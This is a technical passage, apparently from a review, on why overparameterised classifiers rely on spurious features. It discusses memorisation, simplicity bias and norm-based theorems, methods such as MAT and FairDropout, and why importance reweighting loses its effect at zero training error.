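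Their Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on the norm needed with the spurious feature. Let m be the number of minority examples. If the spurious feature has no noise, a weight of 1 on it gives every majority example a score of 1 and every minority example a score of −1. Each minority example then needs an extra 2, at a cost of 4/v, so the total is

squared norm = 1 + 4m/v

To allow for noise, the actual proof uses a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious feature and raises each minority score by 2.61, which gives a squared norm of about 1.7 + 6.8m/v. Neither formula includes the number of majority examples.

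Proposition 2 gives a lower limit on the norm needed with the core feature alone. Whatever positive weight the model puts on the core feature, examples with the wrong sign get a negative score and need memorising. They make up a fixed share of all n examples, so

squared norm ≥ (a positive constant) × n/v

When minority examples are rare enough, m is much smaller than n and the spurious feature needs smaller weights.

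We can calculate the smallest norms for the 1,000 examples above if we assume that v = 1 and that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular. The table gives expected values, and its last two columns are for the true minimum-norm solution, which may combine the two features.

| Minority examples | Squared norm, spurious only | Squared norm, core only | Squared norm, both | Error on new minority examples, both |
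|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 361 | 463 | 225 | 59% |
| 300 | 840 | 463 | 411 | 28% |

The simple count puts the two single-feature solutions in the right order, but it includes only examples with the wrong sign and ignores how far each score must be raised. Training minimises a sum of squares, so raising one score by 2 adds as much to the sum as raising four scores by 1. In the core-only solution with the smallest sum, about 68% of the examples would score below 1 without help from their noise vectors, compared with the 15.9% that have the wrong sign. The solution with the smallest sum overall uses both features, but with 100 minority examples it still misclassifies 59% of new minority examples. That error is close to the plateau of about 55% in the 2020 simulation, which had the same minority share and similar noise.

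### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Theorem 1 has two parts. In the overparameterised part, for every N above some number N₀, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability over the draw of the training data. This holds under all of the following conditions, where M is the number of majority examples.

| Quantity | Condition | Value in the smallest dataset allowed |
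|---|---|---|
| Majority share, M/n | At least 1 − 1/2001 | 200,000 of 200,100 examples |
| Minority examples, m | At least 100 | 100 |
| Core noise variance, c | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Spurious noise variance, s | At most 1/(16 ln(100M)) | At most 0.0037 |
| Total variance of the noise features, v | At most M/600² | At most 0.56 |

In the underparameterised case, the reweighted model has N = 0. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 as the numbers of majority and minority examples go to infinity, if the majority share is exactly 1 − 1/2001, c = 1 and s = 0. After reweighting, the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label, so the best weights are 2/c on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With c = 1, the error approaches 15.9% in every group.

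To prove the overparameterised part, Sagawa and colleagues had to cover solutions that mix the two features. They first used Proposition 1 to bound memorisation in the majority groups. Each memorised example adds at least about 0.81/v to the squared norm, and the minimum-norm solution's squared norm cannot exceed that of the spurious-only solution. The minimum-norm solution can therefore memorise at most about 8.4 majority examples for each minority example. Since there are at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, it memorises less than 0.5% of the majority examples.

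So little memorisation is possible only if the model relies heavily on the spurious feature. Let r be the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature, and ignore the tiny noise in the spurious feature. Then

share of majority examples memorised ≥ Φ(−(1 + r)/√c)

error on new minority examples = Φ((r − 1)/√c)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A larger r reduces the first quantity and increases the second. When c = 1, keeping the first below 0.5% requires r to be at least 1.58, and the minority error is then at least 72%. The approximations in the full proof reduce this to 2/3.

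The image datasets are far from meeting these conditions. Waterbirds has 19 majority images for each minority image, while the theorem requires 2,000. CelebA does not fit the set-up, since 45% of its images would count as minority examples. The 2020 simulation, with a majority share of 90%, does not meet the theorem's conditions either.

The theorem also gives no value for N₀. The proof uses noise vectors so close to perpendicular that N would have to be around n¹², which is more than 10⁶³ for the smallest dataset the theorem allows.

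These extreme numbers come from generous safety margins in the proof, and the effect occurs with far less extreme ones. The calculation above gave a minority error of 59% with a minority share of 10%. When Sagawa and colleagues simulated the linear model, its worst-group error matched that of the earlier random-feature models once both were overparameterised. A more serious question is whether the spurious feature in real images has an advantage because it is less noisy.

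### When the core feature is not noisy

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier based on the core feature might exist but be more complex, for example because it needs a larger norm, and that training might therefore not produce it.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) extend the objection in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, pointing out that in Waterbirds and CelebA the core feature fully determines the label. A model that used it perfectly would have nothing to memorise, so simply counting memorised examples would favour the core feature however small the minority was.

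A maximum-margin classifier can ignore a spurious feature. If the core feature equals y exactly and the spurious one is +1 or −1, there are only four possible inputs. The smallest weights that give all four a score of at least 1 are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, even if 99% of the examples are in the majority group.

Real images differ from this example because some are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random features of MNIST digits and found that the norm increased with the number of training examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. Fitting a few minority examples with the core features then requires much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset with them. A classifier can therefore have a smaller norm if it uses the spurious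 feature for the majority and the core features only as much as is needed to fit the minority.

They proved bounds on this effect when the spurious feature takes values of ±1. Let q be the ratio of the norm needed to fit the minority using core features to the norm needed to fit all the data using them. The weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1, so it is at least 0.8 when q = 0.01 and at most 0.11 when q = 0.9. This explanation doesn't require the core feature to be noisy or the features to differ in simplicity. It still relies on the preference for small weights, but it depends on how hard the examples are to fit instead of how many there are.

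Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a mechanism that does not depend on the final minimum-norm solution. At the start of training, all examples have a similar influence on the weights. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, the first updates increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95%. Later updates may reverse this increase, but only at the slow rate at which training approaches the maximum margin.

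One experiment separated the effect of group imbalance from that of memorisation. It used two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier or add anything new to memorise, but networks trained on the unbalanced version still relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Part of the harm from a small minority group can therefore arise even when using the spurious feature does not reduce how much the network has to memorise.

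### Simplicity as a rival explanation

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks use spurious features because those features are simple. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and six if the classes alternate across seven intervals of the feature's values.

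In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the photograph always indicated the same class. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, and swapping in random photographs did not affect their accuracy. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. A network using the digits would have had no examples to memorise, and one using the photographs very few, so differences in memorisation can hardly explain why the networks ignored the photographs completely.

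Another experiment trained fully connected networks on data with one simple, imperfect feature and other, more complex features that each predicted the label perfectly. The simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The complex features each had seven alternating intervals. The networks could learn them from the same number of examples when the simple feature was absent, but when it was present, they used it alone. They reached a training accuracy of between 98.4% and 99.9% by memorising most of the exceptions to the simple rule, but their test accuracy was only about 95%.

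This result rules out the fewest-examples hypothesis as a general law for neural networks, but is still consistent with a preference for small weights, because a boundary with six pieces may need larger weights than a simple rule plus some memorised exceptions.

The data in these experiments were artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found a related bias on Waterbirds. Their trained model depended mainly on a few directions in its input. This is consistent with a preference for simple features, but those directions could describe the bird, the background or both.

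Networks also tend to learn simple features early, but this doesn't explain why training does not switch to the better feature later. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) makes this objection and attributes the lasting reliance on the simple feature to the preference for large margins. It shows that a linear model can depend on a shortcut even when another linear feature predicts the label perfectly and the model is not overparameterised. Its explanation relies on additional noise in the inputs, which the four-point example lacks.

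*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, because networks trained with squared error learn shortcuts too. However, linear regression also favours solutions with a small norm, so this argument does not rule out an explanation based on small weights.

A feature can also have an advantage because it varies strongly. It then needs only a small weight to have a large effect on predictions, so an L2 penalty suppresses it less. Bombari and Mondelli treat a spurious feature as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as variation in background colour might. When they spread the background's variation more evenly across directions in CIFAR10 photographs of boats and trucks, regression models with an L2 penalty relied less on the background.

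### What would tell them apart

Changing the size of the dataset while keeping its proportions fixed should separate the two explanations. In the counting example, ten times as much data would mean 1,000 minority examples to memorise with the spurious feature and about 1,590 with the core feature, so the spurious feature would still require less memorisation. If the core feature is instead accurate but complex, the complexity it adds to the fit is roughly fixed, while the complexity added by memorising exceptions to the spurious rule grows with the dataset. With enough data, the core feature should then give the simpler fit.

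The linear model can show this if its core feature is weak instead of noisy. Let the core feature be exactly 0.1y, the spurious feature exactly a, and v = 1. A core-only solution needs a weight of 10, which gives a squared norm of 100, and memorises nothing. The spurious-only solution above has a squared norm of 41 with 10 minority examples among 100, and 401 with 100 among 1,000. The true minimum-norm solution uses both features, but it gets every new minority example wrong when fitted to the small dataset and every one right when fitted to the large dataset.

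Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put complexity and exceptions on a common scale. They propose that a network behaves as if it were minimising

bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule

Suppose a background rule is right 95% of the time, and a rule based on the bird is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Encoding the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example with the background rule and none with the bird rule. After about 3,500 examples, the bird rule and the labels together therefore take fewer bits to describe than the background rule and the labels.

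One test of this used handwritten digits, labelled by whether they were below or above 5, with colour as a simple but unreliable cue. Networks used colour when the dataset was small and shape when it was large. When colour was less reliable, they switched to shape at a smaller dataset size, as the theory predicts.

In a second set of experiments, each image also had a small pattern. A network that had learned many of these patterns could predict the training labels better from them than from the shape. Networks relied mainly on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the patterns at large ones. More data can therefore also make a network rely less on the core feature, if a complex spurious feature predicts the training labels better. Across both sets of experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

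A penalty on complexity predicts the switch from colour to shape, but a simple count does not. However, Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity from how quickly networks learned it in isolation, so their predictions already include information about learning speed. Their theory also assumes that a network uses one kind of feature at a time, while the real networks shifted gradually from one to another.

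Noise and complexity are also hard to separate in the 2020 image experiments. The Waterbirds models used random combinations of fixed features from a pretrained network, and a bird that is obvious to a person may be hard to recognise from those combinations. For such a model, a complex core feature behaves like a noisy one. By the simple count, the background has the advantage on Waterbirds if the best available rule for recognising birds misclassifies more than 240 of the 4,795 training images, because 240 are minority images. The 2020 model with the lowest worst-group test error misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group, so a noisy core feature is at least plausible for these models. It is less plausible for networks that learn their own features, because they can get better at recognising birds during training.

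## Whether memorisation causes the failure

According to the fewest-examples hypothesis, a network can classify birds by their background and still reach zero training error because it can memorise the exceptions. If this is why it fails on new minority examples, a network that cannot memorise the exceptions should learn to recognise the birds instead. Researchers have tested this prediction in a linear model and by interfering with trained networks, with mixed results.

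### Memorisation scores and the generalisation gap

The memorisation score measures how much a network's success on a training example depends on training on that example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it using the share of training runs in which the network labels the example correctly, rather than the probability the network assigns to the label. Suppose 100 networks train on a set that includes a photograph of a mallard in a forest, and all of them label it correctly. If only 30 of 100 networks trained without the photograph label it correctly, its score is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. If 97 of those 100 do, the score is 0.03, because the other images were enough to learn the label.

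Estimating memorisation scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used only 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so about 2,800 networks were trained with any given image and about 1,200 without it. This let them use the same networks to score every image.

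Feldman also showed that the average score over a training set has the same expected value as the generalisation gap. An example left out of training acts as a new example, so the second term of the score measures test accuracy. The same reasoning applies within a group. If a network correctly classifies every training image of a waterbird on land but only 60% of new ones, the average score in that group must be about 0.40.

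Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for the Waterbirds training images with TRAK, a method that approximates the effect of leaving an example out without retraining the network. After training with ERM, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups. This confirms that the network had memorised more of the minority, but the scores are largely another way of measuring the gap between training and test accuracy. To show that memorisation causes the failure, an experiment has to change how much a model can memorise.

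### The same spurious feature with and without noise

Bayat and colleagues tested this in a linear model adapted from one by Sagawa and colleagues. The noise features were random numbers unique to each example. The core feature predicted the label perfectly, while the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The spurious feature was five times as large as the core feature, which made it quicker to learn. They trained the model by ERM, once with the random numbers close to zero and once with larger ones.

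Both models learned the spurious feature first and soon classified the majority correctly. The model without usable random numbers still had a high loss on the minority, which it could reduce only by giving the core feature more weight. It eventually reached perfect accuracy on new examples from both groups. The other model used the random numbers to memorise the minority. Once its loss was close to zero, learning the core feature could barely reduce it further, and the model failed on new minority examples.

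The spurious feature was the same in both cases, so the ability to memorise made the difference. But this result depends on a core feature that fits every example. In the 2020 simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious features predicted the label better than the core ones, and with ERM even models too small to fit the training data did badly on the minority. A model can therefore rely on a spurious feature without memorising anything, if that feature is the better predictor on average.

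Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem about the linear model. Let n be the number of training examples, m the number in the majority, γ the size of the spurious feature, and d the number of random numbers per example, each with variance σ². The theorem assumes that n goes to infinity, that the weight penalty shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and that the spurious feature matches the label in more than 50.1% of the training examples. The model then classifies all its training examples correctly, and its behaviour on new examples depends on the noise:

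- If σ approaches zero, the model relies only on the core feature and gets new examples right.
- If σ stays above zero, d is much greater than log n and γ is much greater than σ√(d/m), the model predicts the spurious attribute for new examples, so it gets the minority wrong.

The condition on d makes the vectors of random numbers for different examples nearly perpendicular. The condition on γ ensures that the model learns the spurious feature first.

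These conditions are not sufficient as stated. With a million examples, log n is about 14, so d = 1,000 looks large enough. But a linear model with 1,002 weights has a VC dimension of 1,002, so with 100,000 minority examples, its training and test errors on the minority must be close. It cannot get all the training examples right and all new ones wrong. The second result also requires d to be at least comparable to the number of minority examples, so that there are enough random numbers to memorise them. Overparameterised models can often meet this requirement, so the mechanism remains plausible for them.

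### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues used this idea to design memorisation-aware training (MAT), which does not need group labels for the training data:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training data, using a method that encourages both to rely on the spurious feature.
2. Have each network predict the labels of the half it has not seen.
3. Adjust these predictions for how often each one goes with each true label.
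4. Train a new network, adding the logarithms of the adjusted probabilities to its class scores before computing the loss.
5. Stop when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves.

Suppose the adjusted prediction for the mallard in a forest is 95% landbird and 5% waterbird. Step 4 gives "landbird" a head start of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The new network's own score for "waterbird" must be 2.94 higher than its score for "landbird" for the correct label to reach a probability of 0.5. For a real landbird in a forest, the same head start gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 before the network has learned anything. The new network therefore gains little from learning the background and a lot from learning whatever distinguishes the mallard.

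The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Where no group labels were available for validation, the researchers inferred groups from the mistakes of the two networks in step 1.

| Method | Data with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
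| ERM | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

MAT did about as well as group DRO, which used group labels for every training example. On Waterbirds, two earlier methods with the same information as MAT did slightly better, at 90.4% and 90.5%. The gain on CelebA is very large, but the baseline is uncertain because ERM did worse there with group labels for validation than without them, and one would expect the labels to help. MAT also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA.

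Memorisation scores on Waterbirds were lower and more even across groups after MAT than after ERM. Bayat and colleagues take this as evidence that less memorisation leads to better generalisation. But MAT does not prevent a network from memorising. It makes the background less useful, and a network that has learned to recognise birds has fewer exceptions left to memorise. The drop in memorisation could therefore be a result of learning to recognise birds instead of the cause.

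### Interfering with the neurons that memorise

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that store minority examples. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, then zeroed up to three of its channels and measured the change in training accuracy. (A channel is the set of weights in a convolutional layer that computes one feature.) They chose either the channels with the largest weights or those to which a group's loss was most sensitive.

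Accuracy on a minority group changed by as much as 11.96 percentage points, while accuracy on the majority groups changed by at most 2.15. You et al. conclude that a few "critical neurons" memorise the minority examples and that this memorisation plays a key role in the network's poor performance on minority groups.

However, the network had not memorised most of these examples.

| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
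|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The network misclassified 52% of its training images of landbirds on water, so it was far from interpolating the training data. Its test error on this group was 64%, so memorisation, as measured by the generalisation gap, accounts for only 12 percentage points of the error. Because most of the failure on this group occurred without memorisation, the experiment cannot explain why networks with zero training error fail on minority groups.

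The sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret. A change of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The figures for zeroed channels are absolute values, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell, though replacing the channels with small random weights did lower minority accuracy. Minority images may also be more sensitive to any damage to the network because it classifies them with less confidence.

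The test results provide better evidence that some channels store individual examples. Zeroing the three largest channels changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.72 points, but test accuracy by only 0.31. For landbirds on water, it changed training accuracy by 1.63 points and test accuracy by 2.17. Removing the channels after training therefore had little effect on accuracy for new minority examples, but memorisation may still have stopped the network from learning a better rule during training.

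You et al. tested this with further training. They made a copy of the network without its most critical channels, updated the copy after each pass, and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to as much as 57.8% on CelebA. But the procedure also added contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell images apart, and replaced cross-entropy with squared error. With cross-entropy, accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 71.3%. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from suppressing memorisation.

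Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tested this more directly on CelebA with a network that had a large generalisation gap on blond men. For each of 100 minority images, they removed neurons one after another until the predicted label flipped, choosing neurons that hardly affected other images. Minority images required far fewer removals than images from other groups. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons tied to one minority image increased worst-group accuracy on the test set.

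They then trained a network that kept most of its memorisation in known neurons. In one layer, every example could use the same 20% of the neurons, plus its own fixed, random fifth of the rest. Worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with all the neurons active, similar to ERM, and about 80% with only the shared neurons active. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. But turning off most of a layer might also make the network more likely to label anyone blond, which would raise accuracy on blond men, the worst group, even if the network were no better at recognising hair colour.

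Research on privacy provides evidence against a simple causal link. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an example was in a network's training data. It works best on memorised examples, because a network trained on them is much more confident about them than one that was not. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, found that the most exposed minority group was about ten times as vulnerable as the majority on Waterbirds, and about four times as vulnerable as the least exposed group on two text datasets. Training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features improved worst-group accuracy, but did not consistently reduce this vulnerability or the amount of memorisation.

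Bayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that group DRO somewhat lowered the memorisation scores of waterbirds on land. The two studies may disagree because they measured memorisation differently. If Zhang, Pang and Mauw are right, a network can do better on new minority examples while memorising those in its training set just as much. That would still be compatible with the narrower claim that memorisation can remove the incentive to learn a better rule, but that a training method can supply another incentive without removing the memorisation.

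### When memorising rare examples helps

Preventing memorisation can also make a network worse. Feldman describes data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species photographed from a certain angle. A few are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial share of the data. Some of these have only one example in the training set. Unless the network can infer the label of such an example from the other data, it can fit the example only by memorising it.

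Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the subpopulation is. If about one in n examples belongs to it, where n is the size of the training set, new members are likely to turn up, and the memorised label will help to classify them. If it is far rarer, memorising the example is useless but costs little. A single example does not show which case applies, so the best strategy is to memorise both. Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

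expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates the extra error for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is at least 0.47/n. Guessing among ten equally common classes is wrong 90% of the time, so a learner that guesses on these examples has an error about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

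The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely right than wrong, the learner should memorise the label, even though some such labels will be errors. But when a mislabelled example is similar to many correctly labelled ones, the learner can work out the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on a test image of the same class. Retraining without those training images reduced accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy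 fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the affected images accounted for nearly all of the drop.

Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar objects. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

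These results show that an example can have a high memorisation score without being memorised in the narrower sense, in which the network fits it through details that are useless for similar examples. A high score establishes only that the network could not predict the label from the rest of the data. If the training set has a single photograph of a kingfisher, the photograph's score may be high even if the network learns from it what kingfishers look like.

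Memorisation is harmful when the rest of the data support a better rule and fitting the exceptions one by one removes the training signal for learning it. It is useful when the rest of the data do not determine the label and similar cases will appear later. Waterbirds looks more like the harmful case. It has about 24 training images per species, nearly all with the bird on its usual background. A network that could recognise a mallard on a lake could classify one in a forest without memorising it. But Feldman points out that subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. If a network represents images mainly by their backgrounds, the mallard in a forest may be the only example in its subpopulation.

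Feldman and Zhang expect general limits on memorisation to disproportionately harm under-represented groups, because the model has fewer other examples of those groups to learn from. They note that researchers have already seen this with differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the trained model.

### Using memorisation to find minority examples

Signs of memorisation can help identify minority examples when nobody has labelled the groups. Many earlier methods look for examples that a network gets wrong early in training, so the user has to choose when in training to check. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a fully trained network instead. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes, on the assumption that a memorised fit is more fragile than a general rule.

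Kumar applied it to Waterbirds, then trained a new network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. The last three columns give test accuracy in per cent.

| Group | Flagged in training set | ERM | Balanced by flags | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
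| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

The method flagged 169 of the 240 minority images, along with 293 majority images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These figures come from one dataset and one training run.

Blurring may also identify minority images for a reason other than memorisation. It removes fine details, such as the shape of a beak, but leaves the colours of a forest or a lake. A network that used both the bird and the background would change its answer mainly on images where the background does not match the bird, even if it had memorised none of them.

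Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, approximate an example's memorisation score with its average loss over training, which takes less compute. A single score mixes the difficulty of the bird with that of the background, so a common bird in an unusual place can look harder than a rare bird in its usual one. They therefore compute two scores. The first comes from a network that is trained to favour easy examples and learns mostly the spurious feature. The second comes from a network trained with the first network's predictions added to its own outputs, much as in MAT.

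The method first selects examples with a high spurious score, which are mostly minority examples. It fills any remaining places with other examples, chosen to cover a range of core scores when the selection is small. Fazla and Hashemi then trained networks by ERM, with the classes balanced, on the selected 10% of each dataset. The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious feature, and MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes.

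| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| 10%, chosen by the two scores | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |
| 10%, random but balanced by true groups | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a random selection with balanced groups worked about as well as selection by score, so the scores probably helped there mainly by finding enough minority examples. On the other two datasets, the examples selected by score did better than the balanced ones, although the balanced result for coloured MNIST had a standard deviation of almost 14 points across runs.

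## Why reweighting stops working at zero training error

In the 2020 experiments, reweighting helped small models a great deal but did little or nothing for large ones, which fitted every training example. The basic reason is that when every example has zero loss, the weighted total is also zero, whatever weights the examples are given. The weighted loss therefore doesn't favour a model that recognises birds over one that relies on the background and memorises the exceptions.

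This argument applies directly to squared error, which reaches zero when a model outputs the exact targets. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, so the example weights always have some influence on it, but that influence fades during training because of the shape of the loss.

### A weight of 10 as a shift of 2.3

When a linear classifier gives an example a large score, the logistic loss on that example is very close to e^(−score). Multiplying this by 10 gives

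10 · e^(−score) = e^(−(score − ln 10)), where ln 10 ≈ 2.3

A weight of 10 is equivalent to subtracting 2.3 from the score, and training compensates by raising the score by about 2.3. This matters when scores are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 500. On separable data the scores grow without limit, and the classifier's direction depends only on their relative sizes, so the weight's effect on the direction shrinks towards zero.

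A model wx + b is trained on two examples: x = 1 with label +1 and weight 10, and x = −1 with label −1 and weight 1. Their scores are w + b and w − b. With the exponential loss and very small steps, the scores are about ln(20t) and ln(2t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. At t = 100 they are 7.6 and 5.3, so the decision boundary is at x = −0.18, farther from the example with weight 10. At t = 100 million they are 21.4 and 19.1, and the boundary is at −0.06. It is slowly approaching zero, where it would have been from the start without the weights.

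In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this another way. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times, and repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent tends towards.

### Fading weights in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting also fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR10, using 17 weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks that gave dogs more weight labelled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images labelled as dogs.

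The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. Each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation, so the comparison could hide a small effect of the weighting.

With clean labels, a network could be right to ignore the weights, because a photograph of a cat shows a cat however heavily dogs are weighted. To test a case where the weights should change the ideal classifier, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. If dogs have a weight of 256, the 5% of cat photographs labelled "dog" outweigh the 95% labelled "cat", and a classifier that followed the weights would call every animal a dog. The network fitted the noisy labels, and the weights still had little effect.

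The effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the networks trained with extreme importance weights needed more than 100 passes over the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so reweighting may still work in ordinary fine-tuning.

An L2 penalty restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout did not. This fits the explanation above, because an L2 penalty keeps the scores from growing so large that a shift of 2.3 is negligible, while dropout does not limit them. The penalty also creates a practical problem, since the effect of a given example weight then depends on the penalty's strength. Reweighting still affected a residual network after 1,000 passes if the network used batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why, since the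 scores of these networks also became large.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated part of this work on a smaller scale, with three runs per setting. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, an L2 penalty again restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. When one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty. Vo suspects that differences in the total number of training images played a part. The experiment also used only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

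### Which losses and training methods the theorems cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that fixed weights do not change the final direction of a linear classifier on separable data. Their result covers gradient descent on the exponential and logistic losses, with weights between 1/M and M for some number M. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

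(ln n + D + M) / (γ · ln t)

where n is the number of examples and γ is the maximum margin. D measures how far the weights are from the importance of each example in the maximum-margin solution. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change the speed of training and not its destination. Giving more weight to examples near the boundary speeds it up.

If a linear model cannot separate the data, the example weights have a lasting effect on how it handles the part it cannot separate. Vo saw this with two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 passes, the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the weights, while an MLP that could separate the crescents reached similar results whichever weights were used. This is also why reweighting could help the small models of 2020, which could not avoid some training errors but could make fewer in one group by making more in another.

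Xu and colleagues consider ReLU networks without bias terms, trained with an L2 penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum, however the training examples are weighted. This result is weaker than the linear one, because two networks can have the same margin and still classify new inputs differently.

Many methods adjust the weights during training. Group DRO, for example, keeps increasing the weight of groups with a high loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, therefore studied every method that minimises

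Σᵢ qᵢ(t) · ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

where the weight qᵢ(t) of each example may change at every step t. They assume that each weight settles at a value above zero and that the step size is small enough.

| Loss | Model | L2 penalty | Result of long training |
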